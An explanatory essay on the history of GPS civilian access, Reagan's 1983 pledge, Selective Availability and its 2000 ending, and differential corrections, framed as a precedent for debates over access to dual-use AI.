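# The civilian opening of GPS and Selective Availability as precedents for access to dual-use AI

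## How GPS works and what Reagan's 1983 pledge changed

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a constellation of satellites, run by the US military, whose radio signals let a receiver anywhere on Earth determine its position and the time. The Defense Department built GPS for its own forces and gave the public a less precise signal. For years it deliberately degraded that signal further, a practice called Selective Availability, which it ended in 2000. People now cite this history in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers and governments also have to decide who gets a capability that is useful to almost everyone but that some could use to do harm, and whether rivals should get a weaker version.

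Such a technology is usually called dual-use. The term has a narrow sense in space policy, where Weeden (2025), in *U.S. Policy Decisions That Shaped Civil and Commercial Use of GPS*, applies it to technologies with both military and nonmilitary applications. Brian Weeden is an analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government. In debates about AI, the term often covers anything with both helpful and harmful uses, whether or not those uses are military. For GPS the two senses overlap, because armies can use the civilian signal too. McLaughlin (1997), in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, reported that one American manufacturer had sold civilian-signal receivers to more than 60 military forces.

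### From travel times to a position

Each satellite broadcasts a code and a short message that gives the satellite's orbit and the time. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until it lines up with the incoming one. That shift is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a signal from directly overhead takes roughly a fifteenth of a second to arrive.

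One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere with the satellite at its centre. Three spheres would be enough to settle the position, if the receiver's clock agreed exactly with the atomic clocks on the satellites. An ordinary clock does not, and an error of a millionth of a second throws every distance out by 300 metres. The engineers behind the GPS Joint Program Office's *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974) did not want every user to carry a very precise clock, so they had the receiver measure a fourth satellite instead. (NAVSTAR was the programme's name for GPS.) The clock error is the same in all four measurements, which means the receiver can treat it as one more unknown and solve for it. For each satellite *i*:

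ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, which engineers call a pseudorange because it still includes the clock error. The satellite's known position is (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the receiver's unknown position is (x, y, z), c is the speed of light and b is how far ahead the receiver's clock is. Four satellites give four equations in four unknowns, so the receiver can solve for the correct time as well as its position. Communications and financial networks rely on this timing, and Weeden thinks it is probably worth more to the economy than the navigation.

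The accuracy of a GPS fix depends on the error in the measured distances and on the positions of the satellites. Satellites spread across the sky give a better fix than satellites bunched together. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace et al., 1995), a study for the research institute RAND, describes the final error as the distance error multiplied by a factor for this geometry. The 1974 planners expected the factor to average about three while they had only four test satellites, so a distance error of 5 metres would produce a position error of about 15 metres on the ground.

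The receiver does all this without sending anything back, so the satellites can serve any number of users, and their operator has no way to count or bill those users.

### The civilian and military signals

Every satellite sends two codes. The civilian C/A code is 1,023 bits long and repeats every thousandth of a second, so receivers can find it quickly. The military P code runs ten times as fast and repeats only once a week, after some six trillion bits. Its speed allows finer measurement, because each bit covers about 30 metres of the signal's path, compared with about 300 for the C/A code. The P code also occupies a wider band of frequencies, which makes it harder to jam, and its length makes it hard to counterfeit.

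Military users had a further advantage in the original design because the satellites sent the P code on two frequencies and normally sent the C/A code on only one. The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, slows the two frequencies by different amounts, so a military receiver could compare the signals' arrival times and remove the delay. A basic civilian receiver had to estimate the delay from a model.

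Encryption keeps civilians from using the P code. According to Pace and colleagues, the military officially began encrypting the code in January 1994, and only receivers with the right deciphering chips can use the encrypted version, P(Y). The Precise Positioning Service uses the military signal, and the Standard Positioning Service uses the civilian one. In *Should NAVSTAR Be Used For Civil Navigation?* (1979), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, expected users of both codes to find their position to within about 10 metres and users of the C/A code alone to within 100.

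The armed forces needed the open code too. Many military receivers lock on to the C/A code first and use it to find their place in the much longer P code, which is why the "A" stands for "acquisition".

### The statement of 16 September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The passenger flight from Anchorage to Seoul had drifted off course into prohibited airspace over Soviet military facilities, and the Soviets took it for an American spy plane.

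Fifteen days later Larry Speakes, the White House deputy press secretary, read a two-paragraph statement at his daily briefing. Much of it condemned the Soviet Union, and two sentences were about GPS. Speakes (1983), in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack*, announced that President Reagan had determined that the United States was "prepared to make available to civilian aircraft the facilities of" GPS when the system became operational, which Speakes said would be in 1988. GPS would tell airliners their position in three dimensions.

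Speakes promised nothing more. He gave no figure for accuracy and did not say whether the service would be free, how long it would last, or what would happen to it in a war, when a 1934 law lets the president shut down any radio transmission under US control. He did not mention ships, surveyors or motorists.

Any receiver in range can use an unencrypted satellite broadcast, whether it is on an airliner or a fishing boat, so leaving out the other users mattered less than it might seem. The government could still set the signal's accuracy and try to charge for its use. The date also slipped, and McLaughlin notes that the system was not fully operational until 1995.

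### Whether GPS was closed before 1983

Many books and articles say that GPS belonged to the military until Reagan opened it to civilians after the disaster. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* collects examples, including a 2017 article by Sebastien Roblin, who wrote that until then GPS "had been reserved for the military". Even McLaughlin, who argues against this account, refers in his abstract to a Reagan "directive" that authorised civilian use.

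The programme goes back to 17 April 1973, when William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the armed services to merge their competing satellite navigation projects. His memo said that "civil user needs should be considered in the design of space-borne equipment", a weak obligation that did not promise civilians a signal. Civilians had little say in the design afterwards either, and adapted what the military provided. In the 1990s the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that civilian users had imposed no requirement on the basic system beyond an assurance that the open signal would stay free and keep its stated accuracy.

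The July 1974 programme plan is stronger evidence that the Defense Department meant to let civilians in. It described a P signal that the military could deny to unauthorised users and a C/A signal that civilians as well as the armed forces would receive "in the clear", meaning without encryption. The "C" stood for "clear" in that plan and only later came to mean "coarse". The mere existence of two codes is weaker evidence, though McLaughlin relies on it, because the designers wanted the open code to help receivers acquire the P code whether or not any civilian used it. Civilian access also had a precedent in Transit, the Navy's earlier satellite system, which had been open to civilians since 1967. By McLaughlin's figures, Transit had nearly 39,000 users by 1983, of whom only 800 were military.

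By 1978 civilian use of GPS had become a budget question. GAO's *Navigation Planning* (March 1978) reviewed 13 navigation systems and suggested that only four, and parts of a fifth, might still be needed because GPS satellites could replace the rest. Congress then passed a law requiring the president to study how to reduce the overlap among systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, was already evaluating GPS and planned to decide by 1982 what role to give it. In its 1979 report, GAO estimated that more than 396,000 American vessels might be using GPS by 1990, in addition to the 240,000 civil aircraft that an FAA study had assumed.

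Still, expecting access to GPS was not the same as having a right to it, and early GAO reports suggest that civilian access was not settled from the start. In April 1978, GAO's *Status Of The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* listed the users as the armed services "and possibly" military allies and civilians. A year later, GAO reported that until about mid-1978 people had widely assumed that the Defense Department would always allow free access to the signals, but that the department was now considering ways to reduce their accuracy because adversaries might exploit it. The FAA could not make GPS its main navigation system without assured access, which it did not have.

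The Defense Department partly settled it on 7 April 1981, with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department said that once GPS was operational, it would give the "worldwide civil/commercial community" the best C/A accuracy that national security allowed. It projected an accuracy of 200 metres "spherical error probable", meaning that half of all fixes would fall within 200 metres of the true position, and said it would review the figure every year. The notice seems to have drawn little attention, but it was broader and more exact than the statement Speakes read out more than two years later, because it covered every civilian user and gave an accuracy figure. McLaughlin, who quotes the notice, calls the substance of the 1983 announcement a "done deal".

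There is also some evidence that civilians were already buying receivers before the shootdown. *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast*, a post on the website of the GPS history *GPS Declassified*, reports that nonmilitary receivers were on the market at least a year earlier, and the Space Review article names one of them, the TI 4100. But McLaughlin dates the first civilian receiver to 1984 and says it cost $150,000 and took two men to carry. This evidence is the weakest part of the case against the popular account, but the documents support that case well enough without it.

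Weeden reports that, apart from Reagan's 1983 press release, no record exists of any presidential directive that changed the GPS programme in substance, and that former officials from several administrations could not recall any policy that changed because of the statement. The Reagan Library's *Global Positioning System for International Civil Use Post KAL007 Shootdown* (2021), an archivists' guide to the relevant papers, lists the press release and a National Security Council case file, but no directive. The archivists warn that classified items may be missing from the files they list, so a secret order is possible, although the officials concerned would have to have forgotten it.

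### What the statement did change

Weeden rejects the popular account but thinks the statement mattered. It made an obscure military programme famous and let the United States contrast its own openness with Soviet conduct while the world was watching. He thinks it probably also sped up civil aviation's existing plans. Sarah Laskow's article in *The Atlantic*, one of those The Space Review criticises, made a similar claim, that Reagan "decided to speed up the timeline for civilian use".

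The official timetable partly supports that view. In January 1981, the secretaries of defense and transportation had signed a plan for their departments to make a preliminary choice of future navigation systems in 1983, consult the affected groups and reach a final decision in 1986. Reagan's announcement came at the start of that process and, as McLaughlin observes, appeared to bypass it. Once the president had publicly offered GPS to the world's airlines, the two departments would have found it awkward to conclude that civil aviation should do without it.

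Several former officials told Weeden that people inside the government kept citing the 1983 statement in later disputes between agencies as the founding goal of civilian GPS. These are recollections from decades afterwards, and nobody can say how the disputes would have gone without the statement. But the civilian side had good reason to cite a president, since the Defense Department both paid for the system and ran it. The programme's funding was also insecure. Pace and colleagues recount that the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut about 30 percent from its budget for 1981 to 1986, and that between 1980 and 1982 the programme lost all its funding until the same office restored it. A president's public promise presumably made the planned civilian service harder to drop.

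The statement did not settle whether users would have to pay for GPS. In 1984, Congress had the Defense Department study whether to charge them. GAO had pointed out in 1979 that the government could hardly tax American users fairly when it could not measure foreign use. Weeden finds that the idea of fees made little progress, largely because charging would have discouraged the wide use that officials wanted and given other countries a reason to build their own systems.

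In the pledge, Reagan publicly committed to a civilian service that the Defense Department had already planned and had announced two years earlier. The department still controlled the accuracy of the civilian signal and could raise or lower it as its view of national security changed.

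## Selective Availability: how the civilian signal was degraded and how users corrected it

The Defense Department had decided to lower the civilian signal's accuracy more than three years before Reagan's pledge. At first it planned to protect only the military signal because it expected the civilian one to be too imprecise for an enemy to want, but tests with real equipment showed otherwise. On 21 February 1980, Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee that the civilian signal was "much better than we anticipated" and could help an adversary. *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations* (Beser and Parkinson 1981), a study for NASA, reprints part of his testimony.

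Dinneen proposed an accuracy of about 200 metres at the 50 percent level, the figure the department published in its 1981 notice. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended a slightly coarser accuracy, but the department compromised on 200 metres as the threshold at which civil aviation and shipping might widely adopt GPS.

The testimony also shows that Dinneen announced the degradation in 1980, three years before the decision to give civilians access. *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (McGee, 1999), a monograph for the US Army's staff college, instead presents the degradation as the department's response to that decision.

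The main fear was that an enemy would use GPS to guide weapons. Beser and Parkinson thought the civilian signal would be little use to an enemy in battle because it was easy to jam and counterfeit. They saw more danger in the military signal, but doubted that a hostile country would pay to equip its forces with receivers for a system the United States could falsify at any time. They still accepted that the department had an objective basis for concern.

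### How the degradation worked

Selective Availability could falsify the time and the orbit that each satellite broadcast. The first method, called dithering, varied the satellite's clock by small, irregular amounts, so signals left slightly early or late. The second altered the orbital data in the satellite's message, so the receiver calculated its own position using the wrong position for the satellite.

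Users could easily have measured and subtracted a constant error, so the errors had to keep changing. They looked random, but a secret sequence generated them, and a military receiver with the right cryptographic key could calculate and remove each one. Military receivers needed this correction because the same clock drives both the civilian and military codes.

The department switched the degradation on in 1990, using the Block II satellites that were replacing the original test models. By then it had settled on a milder level than Dinneen's. The government promised civilian users a horizontal accuracy of 100 metres, 95 percent of the time. Its 1980 navigation plan treated the originally proposed 200 metres at the 50 percent level as equivalent to about 500 metres at roughly the 95 percent level, so the final standard was about five times as accurate.

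*The Global Positioning System*, a 1995 RAND study, gave the official civilian accuracy with the degradation off as 20 to 30 metres. Actual performance was better. *The Global Positioning System: Charting the Future*, a separate report to Congress that year by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, cited recent measurements of 5 to 10 metres, 95 percent of the time, depending on the receiver and the state of the ionosphere. Without the deliberate errors, an ordinary civilian receiver could therefore match the specification of about 21 metres for the service reserved for the armed forces.

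A receiver that stayed in one place could partly correct the degraded signal by averaging its readings, because the errors varied around the true value. Pace and colleagues estimated that a standard civilian set could locate a target to about 10 metres this way. The degradation therefore hindered a missile or aircraft in flight more than an agent recording the coordinates of an airfield before a war.

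### The Gulf War

The department had to switch the degradation off within months of switching it on, because its own troops were using civilian receivers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American forces prepared to fight in a desert with few landmarks, where GPS was very useful, but military receivers were scarce. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), an article on the law and security site Lawfare, puts the supply of the main portable military set at 550. Soldiers taped commercial receivers to their vehicles instead, and some reportedly asked their parents to post them. One model of the period, the Magellan NAV 1000, was a $3,000 device for boaters and hikers.

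Those receivers had no keys, so the degradation would have affected them as much as any enemy's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) reports that the Pentagon turned off the degradation during the war so that troops could get the full benefit of their commercial receivers. Pace and colleagues date the suspension to 1990–91, during both the build-up and the fighting, and note another in 1994, when American forces intervened in Haiti. Porteous and Kaplan leave out the suspension and describe the soldiers' receivers as degraded, which overstates the handicap. Their larger point still holds, because the Pentagon could help its own troops only by giving Iraq the same accuracy.

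The problem continued after the war, and by the mid-1990s US forces had tens of thousands of civilian receivers. Pace and colleagues considered these receivers' vulnerability to jamming a more serious weakness than the deliberate errors in the signal.

### Differential GPS

Outside such operations the degradation stayed on, and civilians who needed accuracy better than 100 metres had to correct the errors themselves. They used differential GPS, which relies on a receiver at a known location.

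Suppose a clock error makes a satellite's signal leave 100 nanoseconds late. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so every receiver measures a distance to the satellite that is 30 metres too long. A receiver at a precisely surveyed station can calculate the true distance, compare it with the measured one and broadcast an instruction to subtract 30 metres from that satellite's range. A receiver on a boat 50 kilometres away applies the correction before calculating its position. The clock error is the same in every direction, so the correction removes all of it, however far the boat is from the station.

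False orbital data are slightly harder to correct, because their effect depends on where the receiver is. But the satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and the boat and the station see it from almost the same direction. Beser and Parkinson showed that the range error left after correction is at most:

e = d × S / r

Here d is the error in the satellite's reported position, S is the distance between the user and the station, and r is the distance to the satellite. If the satellite's reported position is wrong by 100 metres, the boat's remaining range error is at most 100 × 50/20,000, or 0.25 metres. In Beser and Parkinson's example, the user was 100 kilometres from the station and the orbital error was 1 kilometre. That left up to 5 metres of range error, which became about 15 metres of position error once they allowed for typical satellite geometry.

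Corrections also became outdated, because the dithered clock kept changing. If the deliberate error was changing by 0.2 metres per second, again an illustrative figure, a correction five seconds old would be wrong by a metre. Stations could reduce this problem by also sending the error's rate of change, so receivers could project the correction forward. They still had to send updates often, which used radio bandwidth.

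Differential GPS also removed natural errors. Signals reaching two receivers 100 kilometres apart pass through nearly the same patch of ionosphere, and Beser and Parkinson calculated that the delays would differ by no more than about 0.14 metres. As a result, a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected military one. Pace and colleagues give accuracies of about 5 metres for differential GPS and 21 metres for the military service.

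Beser and Parkinson proposed all this as the answer to the degradation nine years before it began. Bradford Parkinson had been the GPS programme's first director. Their study concerned helicopters, which often fly low and land far from any airport's navigation beacons. A station on an offshore oil rig, for example, would give its most accurate corrections as the helicopter came in to land.

Texas Instruments tested differential GPS by flying a helicopter around a course at the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, on legs of about 10 kilometres. Without corrections, the horizontal error was about 20 metres and the vertical error about 40. When the crew selected the differential mode, both fell at once to about 5 metres. In further results from four days in January 1980, horizontal errors averaged 3.6 to 5 metres. The test showed that a ground station could remove satellite errors without knowing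 their cause. It did not show how the method would cope with a dithered clock or over long distances, because the original errors came from out-of-date orbital data rather than deliberate falsification, and the helicopter was probably only 10 to 15 kilometres from the reference receiver.

### Correction services before 2000

By the mid-1990s customers could buy corrections. Air & Space Forces Magazine described subscription services that sent them over phone lines or spare capacity in FM radio broadcasts, each covering a fairly small area. Companies exploring for oil in the North Sea already relied on differential GPS. In the United States, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were setting up a network of free radio beacons for shipping. In late 1999 McGee described corrections as available around selected larger harbours and airports.

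The FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) was more ambitious, and it was still under construction when the degradation ended in May 2000. *Charting the Future* describes a plan in which 24 reference stations across the country would measure the errors and two master stations would combine the results. Geostationary satellites would broadcast corrections to the whole United States on a signal resembling GPS's own. The FAA awarded a $475 million development contract in 1995 but did not commission the system for aviation until 2003.

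As Porteous and Kaplan observe, the Department of Transportation was by then spending federal money on WAAS to reverse errors that the Department of Defense was deliberately inserting. WAAS would also correct natural errors and warn pilots within seconds if a satellite's signal became unreliable, so aviation had reasons to want it even if the degradation ended.

### Whether encryption held better

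Porteous and Kaplan considered the encryption of the military signal "not so easily compromised" as Selective Availability. This is true of the code itself, but civilians recovered part of what the encryption withheld. Surveyors wanted the military signal's second frequency to correct for the ionosphere, and until encryption began in 1994 they could use the published P code. After that, manufacturers found ways to use the signal without the keys.

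One way, codeless tracking, relied on each satellite sending the same encrypted code on both frequencies. The receiver could compare the two incoming signals and measure how much later one arrived, without needing its own copy of the code. Semi-codeless tracking also used what engineers knew about the encryption, which multiplied the published P code by a secret code that ran about twenty times more slowly. A receiver could remove the P code and then track the remaining signal for the length of each secret bit.

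Both methods lost much of the signal's strength. A surveyor with a good antenna and a clear view of the sky could accept that loss, but it made the receivers a poor choice for a fast-moving weapon or a battlefield with jammers. The methods also did not reveal the secret code, let anyone counterfeit the military signal, or remove the deliberate clock errors, which surveyors still needed a reference station to correct. Encryption held up better than the deliberate errors mainly because anyone who knew their own position could measure the errors and share the corrections, but nobody could work out the secret code that way.

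### What the accuracy was worth to an enemy

If users could easily correct the errors, the remaining case for degrading the signal depended on how much harm this prevented. RAND's 1995 study, which the White House science office had commissioned, gave the most detailed public estimate. Pace and colleagues focused on the uses of GPS that seemed most dangerous to US forces, and modelled how accurately missiles would land with the degraded signal, the undegraded signal and differential corrections.

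They began with the Scud B, a Soviet design that many developing countries owned, and the No Dong 1, a longer-range North Korean missile. A ballistic missile misses for several independent reasons, and the separate errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The largest errors therefore account for most of the total. For a Scud fired 300 kilometres, Pace and colleagues assumed errors along the line of flight of 440 metres from re-entry into the atmosphere, 400 metres from imprecise engine cut-off, and 100 metres from each of five other causes. Combined, these come to about 640 metres. GPS could correct four of the smaller errors, those in the launch position and the guidance instruments, but removing all four would reduce the total only to about 600 metres. The gain is larger across the line of flight, where guidance errors matter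 more.

Without GPS, half of the Scuds fired would land within 730 metres of the target, and GPS improved that accuracy by about 20 percent. For the No Dong, with a baseline of 1,850 metres, the improvement was about 25 percent. Pace and colleagues judged that these gains came "to no appreciable effect", since both missiles would still miss by hundreds of metres. Degrading the signal made almost no difference, because the errors it added were tiny compared with those GPS could not fix. These results come from a model that used assumed error figures. But the model also assumed that GPS would correct every guidance error, so a real Scud would probably have gained less.

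The case for degrading the signal was stronger for a more modern missile. Pace and colleagues modelled one with a range of 600 kilometres, better engine control and a warhead that separated cleanly. Half of these missiles would land within 600 metres of the target without GPS, 215 metres with the degraded signal and 160 metres with the undegraded one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the degraded signal, which the United States already provided for free.

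Cruise missiles were a greater concern. They fly like aircraft, often for an hour or longer, and the inertial instruments that track their motion drift throughout the flight. The instruments a developing country could legally buy became less accurate than degraded GPS after about two minutes. GPS does not drift, so a cheap receiver could replace guidance equipment that export controls kept such countries from buying.

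Whether the degradation helped against such a missile depended on the target and the warhead. A missile with a conventional warhead would probably miss a single wooden building using the degraded signal, but could hit it using the undegraded signal. Hitting a sturdy industrial building required the accuracy of differential GPS. Ports, warehouses and airfields were large enough to hit with the degraded signal, and a missile carrying a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon could land hundreds of metres off and still be effective. All of this assumes that the attacker knew the target's exact location and that the missile got past air defences.

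Differential GPS reduced the benefit of degrading the signal even where degradation helped. Pace and colleagues warned that where correction networks existed, hostile weapons using them could appear within 12 to 18 months. Such networks were also hard to contain. In their model of Northeast Asia, 13 shipping beacons covered large areas, and much more at night, when the signals reflected off the ionosphere. A beacon might stand in a neutral country and guide civilian ships safely, which would make it difficult to jam or bomb.

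Still, they rated the existing threat as minor. Likely adversaries had from tens to a few hundred precision weapons. By comparison, the United States had fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iraq in 1991, and these were only a small part of its precision attacks. Hostile use of GPS could lead to American deaths and help an enemy hit fixed targets, but it was unlikely to stop the United States from winning a regional war.

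Pace and colleagues then set out the arguments for keeping the degradation on in peacetime and for turning it off, with a reply to each:

| Peacetime policy | Argument for | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| On | Denies adversaries the high accuracy that some military missions need | The degraded signal meets many military needs, and differential GPS gets round the errors |
| On | Shows political resolve and may discourage foreign forces from depending on GPS | Encourages reliance on differential GPS or rival systems such as Russia's GLONASS |
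| On | Turning it back on later would be difficult | A clear policy on when to reactivate it would reduce this concern |
| On | Keeps accurate velocity data from ballistic missiles | Other large errors remain, and differential GPS can supply the data |
| On | Benefits companies that sell corrections and gives them an edge over foreign rivals | Only certain firms benefit, and the advantage could vanish quickly |
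| Off | Promotes international acceptance of GPS | Foreign users worry more about US military control than about the degradation |
| Off | Gives every user better accuracy, with less need for corrections | Companies that sell corrections lose revenue |
| Off | Corrections need less frequent updates, which saves radio spectrum | The saving is not significant |

The replies to the security arguments are stronger than the replies to the arguments for turning Selective Availability off, apart from the trivial one about spectrum. The third security argument is the hardest to dismiss. A written policy could say when the degradation would return, but once airlines and businesses depended on the better signal, any president would find it hard to take away. Pace and colleagues did not recommend ending the degradation at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they thought the government should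 decide only after it had developed other ways to deny GPS to an enemy.

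## Why the United States stopped degrading GPS in 2000, and what followed

President Clinton took a similar approach in March 1996, when he approved the first national policy on GPS. He promised to end the degradation but gave the military time to find a substitute. Weeden reports that officials debated the policy for nearly a year, often contentiously. The Defense Department saw civilian correction systems such as WAAS as a threat to national security, while the Transportation Department saw the deliberate errors as an obstacle to safer flying.

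The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), a fact sheet on Clinton's directive, states that he intended to end Selective Availability "within a decade", while giving the armed forces enough time and resources to prepare to operate without it. Starting in 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue it, with advice from the secretary of defense and other officials. The Defense Department had to develop other ways to prevent hostile use of GPS "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses". A permanent board, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation departments, would manage the system.

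Congress wrote a similar duty into law in November 1997. *Global Positioning System*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of defense to develop measures against hostile use that make it unnecessary to degrade the signal continuously. The Defense Department called this work navigation warfare, which meant denying satellite navigation to an enemy in one region, mainly by jamming, while keeping it for U.S. forces.

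### The decision of May 2000

Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence, ordered a plan for ending the degradation in December 1998. He described what followed at the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), led by Clinton's science adviser. The military's Joint Staff worked with the armed services and intelligence agencies for 14 months, and in February 2000 recommended reducing the deliberate errors to zero. The joint board took up the recommendation in March. Clinton approved it on 28 April and announced it on 1 May.

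The satellites stopped adding errors shortly after midnight in Washington, and stations from Alaska to Antarctica recorded the change within a minute or two. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, gives before-and-after measurements from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky. The radius containing 95 percent of the station's position readings shrank from 45 metres on 1 May to 6.3 metres on 3 May.

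That was a sevenfold improvement. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, had promised civilians accuracy "up to 10 times" better, but the gain depended on the receiver. The National Research Council's 1995 report, *The Global Positioning System*, put the typical range error from Selective Availability at 24 metres, compared with 7 metres from the ionosphere and less than 4 from any other source. Combined, these errors come to about 25 metres with Selective Availability and 8 without it, only a threefold improvement. The Kentucky receiver did better because it could remove the ionospheric error, which an ordinary civilian set could not.

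Aviation Today, a trade magazine, reported in July 2000 that many observers had expected the United States to stop degrading GPS in 2003 or 2004. Officials at the briefing called the change six years early, but 2006 was the deadline in Clinton's plan. He had scheduled the first annual review for 2000, so he acted at about the earliest point in the plan.

### Why the government acted when it did

Money told reporters that the timing depended only on whether the military could deny GPS to an adversary in a particular area. A final test shortly before the February recommendation had convinced the department that it could. He would not say how the method worked or how large an area it covered, so outsiders could not check his account. But the 1996 directive and the 1997 law had already called for such a capability, so Money probably did not invent the condition afterwards.

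Langhorne Bond, a former head of the FAA, argued in *The Significance of SA Off* (2000) that agencies with full knowledge of anti-jamming technology would not have taken the risk of leaving American troops to rely on jammers unless jamming worked. His inference is reasonable, even though he was addressing an association that promoted Loran, an older ground-based navigation system, and had an interest in hearing that GPS was vulnerable.

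Regional jamming explains why the Pentagon agreed to stop degrading GPS, but not why anyone wanted it to stop. Part of the reason is differential GPS, which corrects errors in the signal. According to Aviation Today, these corrections had made the degradation steadily less relevant to surveyors, pilots landing in poor visibility and others who needed high precision. The magazine also noted that nobody offering theories online had suggested that the military's study had simply found the degradation unnecessary. However, correction services had existed for years by 2000, so they explain the 1996 policy better than they explain why the degradation ended when it did. They also didn't help hikers and motorists with ordinary receivers.

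Industry wanted the change too. James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said at the briefing that the better the accuracy from basic receivers, "the more GPS receivers you're going to sell". The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. This is good evidence of commercial interest, but that interest also predated 2000.

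Porteous and Kaplan suggest that the Pentagon also had something to gain. In a 1997 memorandum, the Transportation Department agreed to fund a second coded civilian signal while the Defense Department investigated an "enhanced, exclusive military capability". The civilian code would not go live on the second frequency until the new military capability was working. Porteous and Kaplan infer that the Pentagon used civilian growth to justify modernising GPS when defence budgets were tight. The memorandum concerns a bargain over new signals, so it is only indirect evidence about the decision to end the degradation.

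The role of Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe was planning, is harder to judge. *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (Ricanati, 2025) reports that people familiar with the decision considered the European plans part of the motive. It cites Weeden's 2017 dissertation, *Case Study of the Interagency Process for Making Presidential Policy Decisions*, which drew on interviews. The day after the announcement, NASA administrator Dan Goldin flew to a satellite navigation conference in Scotland to deliver the news. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* describes the message as meant for the world "but particularly Europe".

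Baker denied that foreign systems were a factor in the decision. The European Commission also published its Galileo proposal two months after Money began his review, although the European Union had first approved a satellite navigation programme in 1994. Clinton's 1996 policy already aimed to make GPS the world standard, and Weeden thinks this was partly to give other countries less reason to build competing systems. Goldin's trip shows that Washington wanted Europeans to notice the decision, but not that Galileo caused it.

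Reporters also asked about a world radio conference opening the following week, where the United States expected to defend GPS frequencies. Money said the decision would be welcome there but denied that the conference was the reason for it. Others suspected the decision was a favour to Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, but Aviation Today offered no evidence of this.

Corrections and commercial demand probably explain why Clinton decided in 1996 to end the degradation, and the jamming test explains why the military accepted this in 2000. Galileo may have made officials more eager to act as soon as they could, but the public evidence for that is second-hand.

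### How M-code separates the military signal

In 2000, jamming the civilian GPS signal could also interfere with the military one, because the two codes share the same centre frequency. Porteous and Kaplan explain that a jammer strong enough to deny GPS to an enemy 200 miles away might also disrupt the military signal for American troops near the jammer. The military code could withstand about ten times as much jamming power as the civilian code (10 decibels), but a soldier close to a powerful jammer might need more protection than that.

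The answer was a new military signal called M-code, which keeps most of its power away from the centre frequency. The satellite multiplies the signal by an additional wave that alternates much more slowly than the main radio wave. The effect is easiest to see with two cosine waves:

cos(2πf꜀t) × cos(2πfₛt) = ½ cos[2π(f꜀ − fₛ)t] + ½ cos[2π(f꜀ + fₛ)t]

Here f꜀ is the centre frequency, fₛ is the frequency of the additional wave and t is time. The product's power lies at two frequencies, one below the centre and one above, with none at the centre itself. M-code uses a square wave instead of a cosine, and its code spreads the power around each of these frequencies, but the principle is the same. US forces can therefore jam the centre, where civilian receivers work, and still use the military signal on either side.

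Porteous and Kaplan include M-code among the technical developments that drove the end of Selective Availability. It could have contributed only as a plan, because the United States was still developing it at the end of 2001. Money's final test, whatever it involved, therefore did not depend on satellites broadcasting M-code. M-code also required new satellites, receivers and control software. One programme for the ground control system cost $6.3 billion before the US Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

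### What the better signal was worth

The best-known economic estimate before the decision was a 1994 market analysis that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton prepared for the National Research Council. Porteous and Kaplan report that it forecast $42 billion in sales of GPS receivers and systems from 1994 to 2004 with the degradation and $64 billion without it. The $22 billion difference is a forecast of sales, not of benefits to users, and the degradation continued for more than half of that period.

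Discussions of the 2000 decision often cite a much larger figure, a 2019 estimate by the research institute RTI International that GPS produced about $1.4 trillion in economic benefits for the United States between 1984 and 2017. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored the study. Weeden notes that RTI considered the total only a rough order of magnitude. Ricanati adds that about 90 percent of the benefits came in the 2010s and that the study left out aviation.

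The $1.4 trillion estimate covers GPS as a whole, including its timing signals. Some of that value would have existed even if the degradation had continued, and some depended on smartphones, digital maps and cheap computing. Porteous and Kaplan cite the figure while describing what followed the end of Selective Availability, so a reader could mistakenly credit the whole amount to that decision.

Ricanati, an economist at Princeton, tried to isolate one part of the gain by studying delays on US domestic flights. The data covered about 11 million flights in 1999 and 2000. For each flight, Ricanati subtracted the departure delay from the arrival delay to find how much time the aircraft had lost or gained on the way. The study then compared how these delays changed after 2 May in each year:

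effect = (after − before)₂₀₀₀ − (after − before)₁₉₉₉

Ricanati subtracted the 1999 change to remove normal seasonal patterns, such as busy summer airports, and used the share of cancelled flights at each airport as a substitute for weather data. With that weather adjustment, average delays grew by 0.96 minutes after 2 May 1999 but by only 0.35 minutes after the same date in 2000. Ricanati attributed the difference, 0.617 minutes or 37 seconds per flight, to better GPS. The effect was larger for flights of 2,000 to 2,500 miles, at nearly three minutes.

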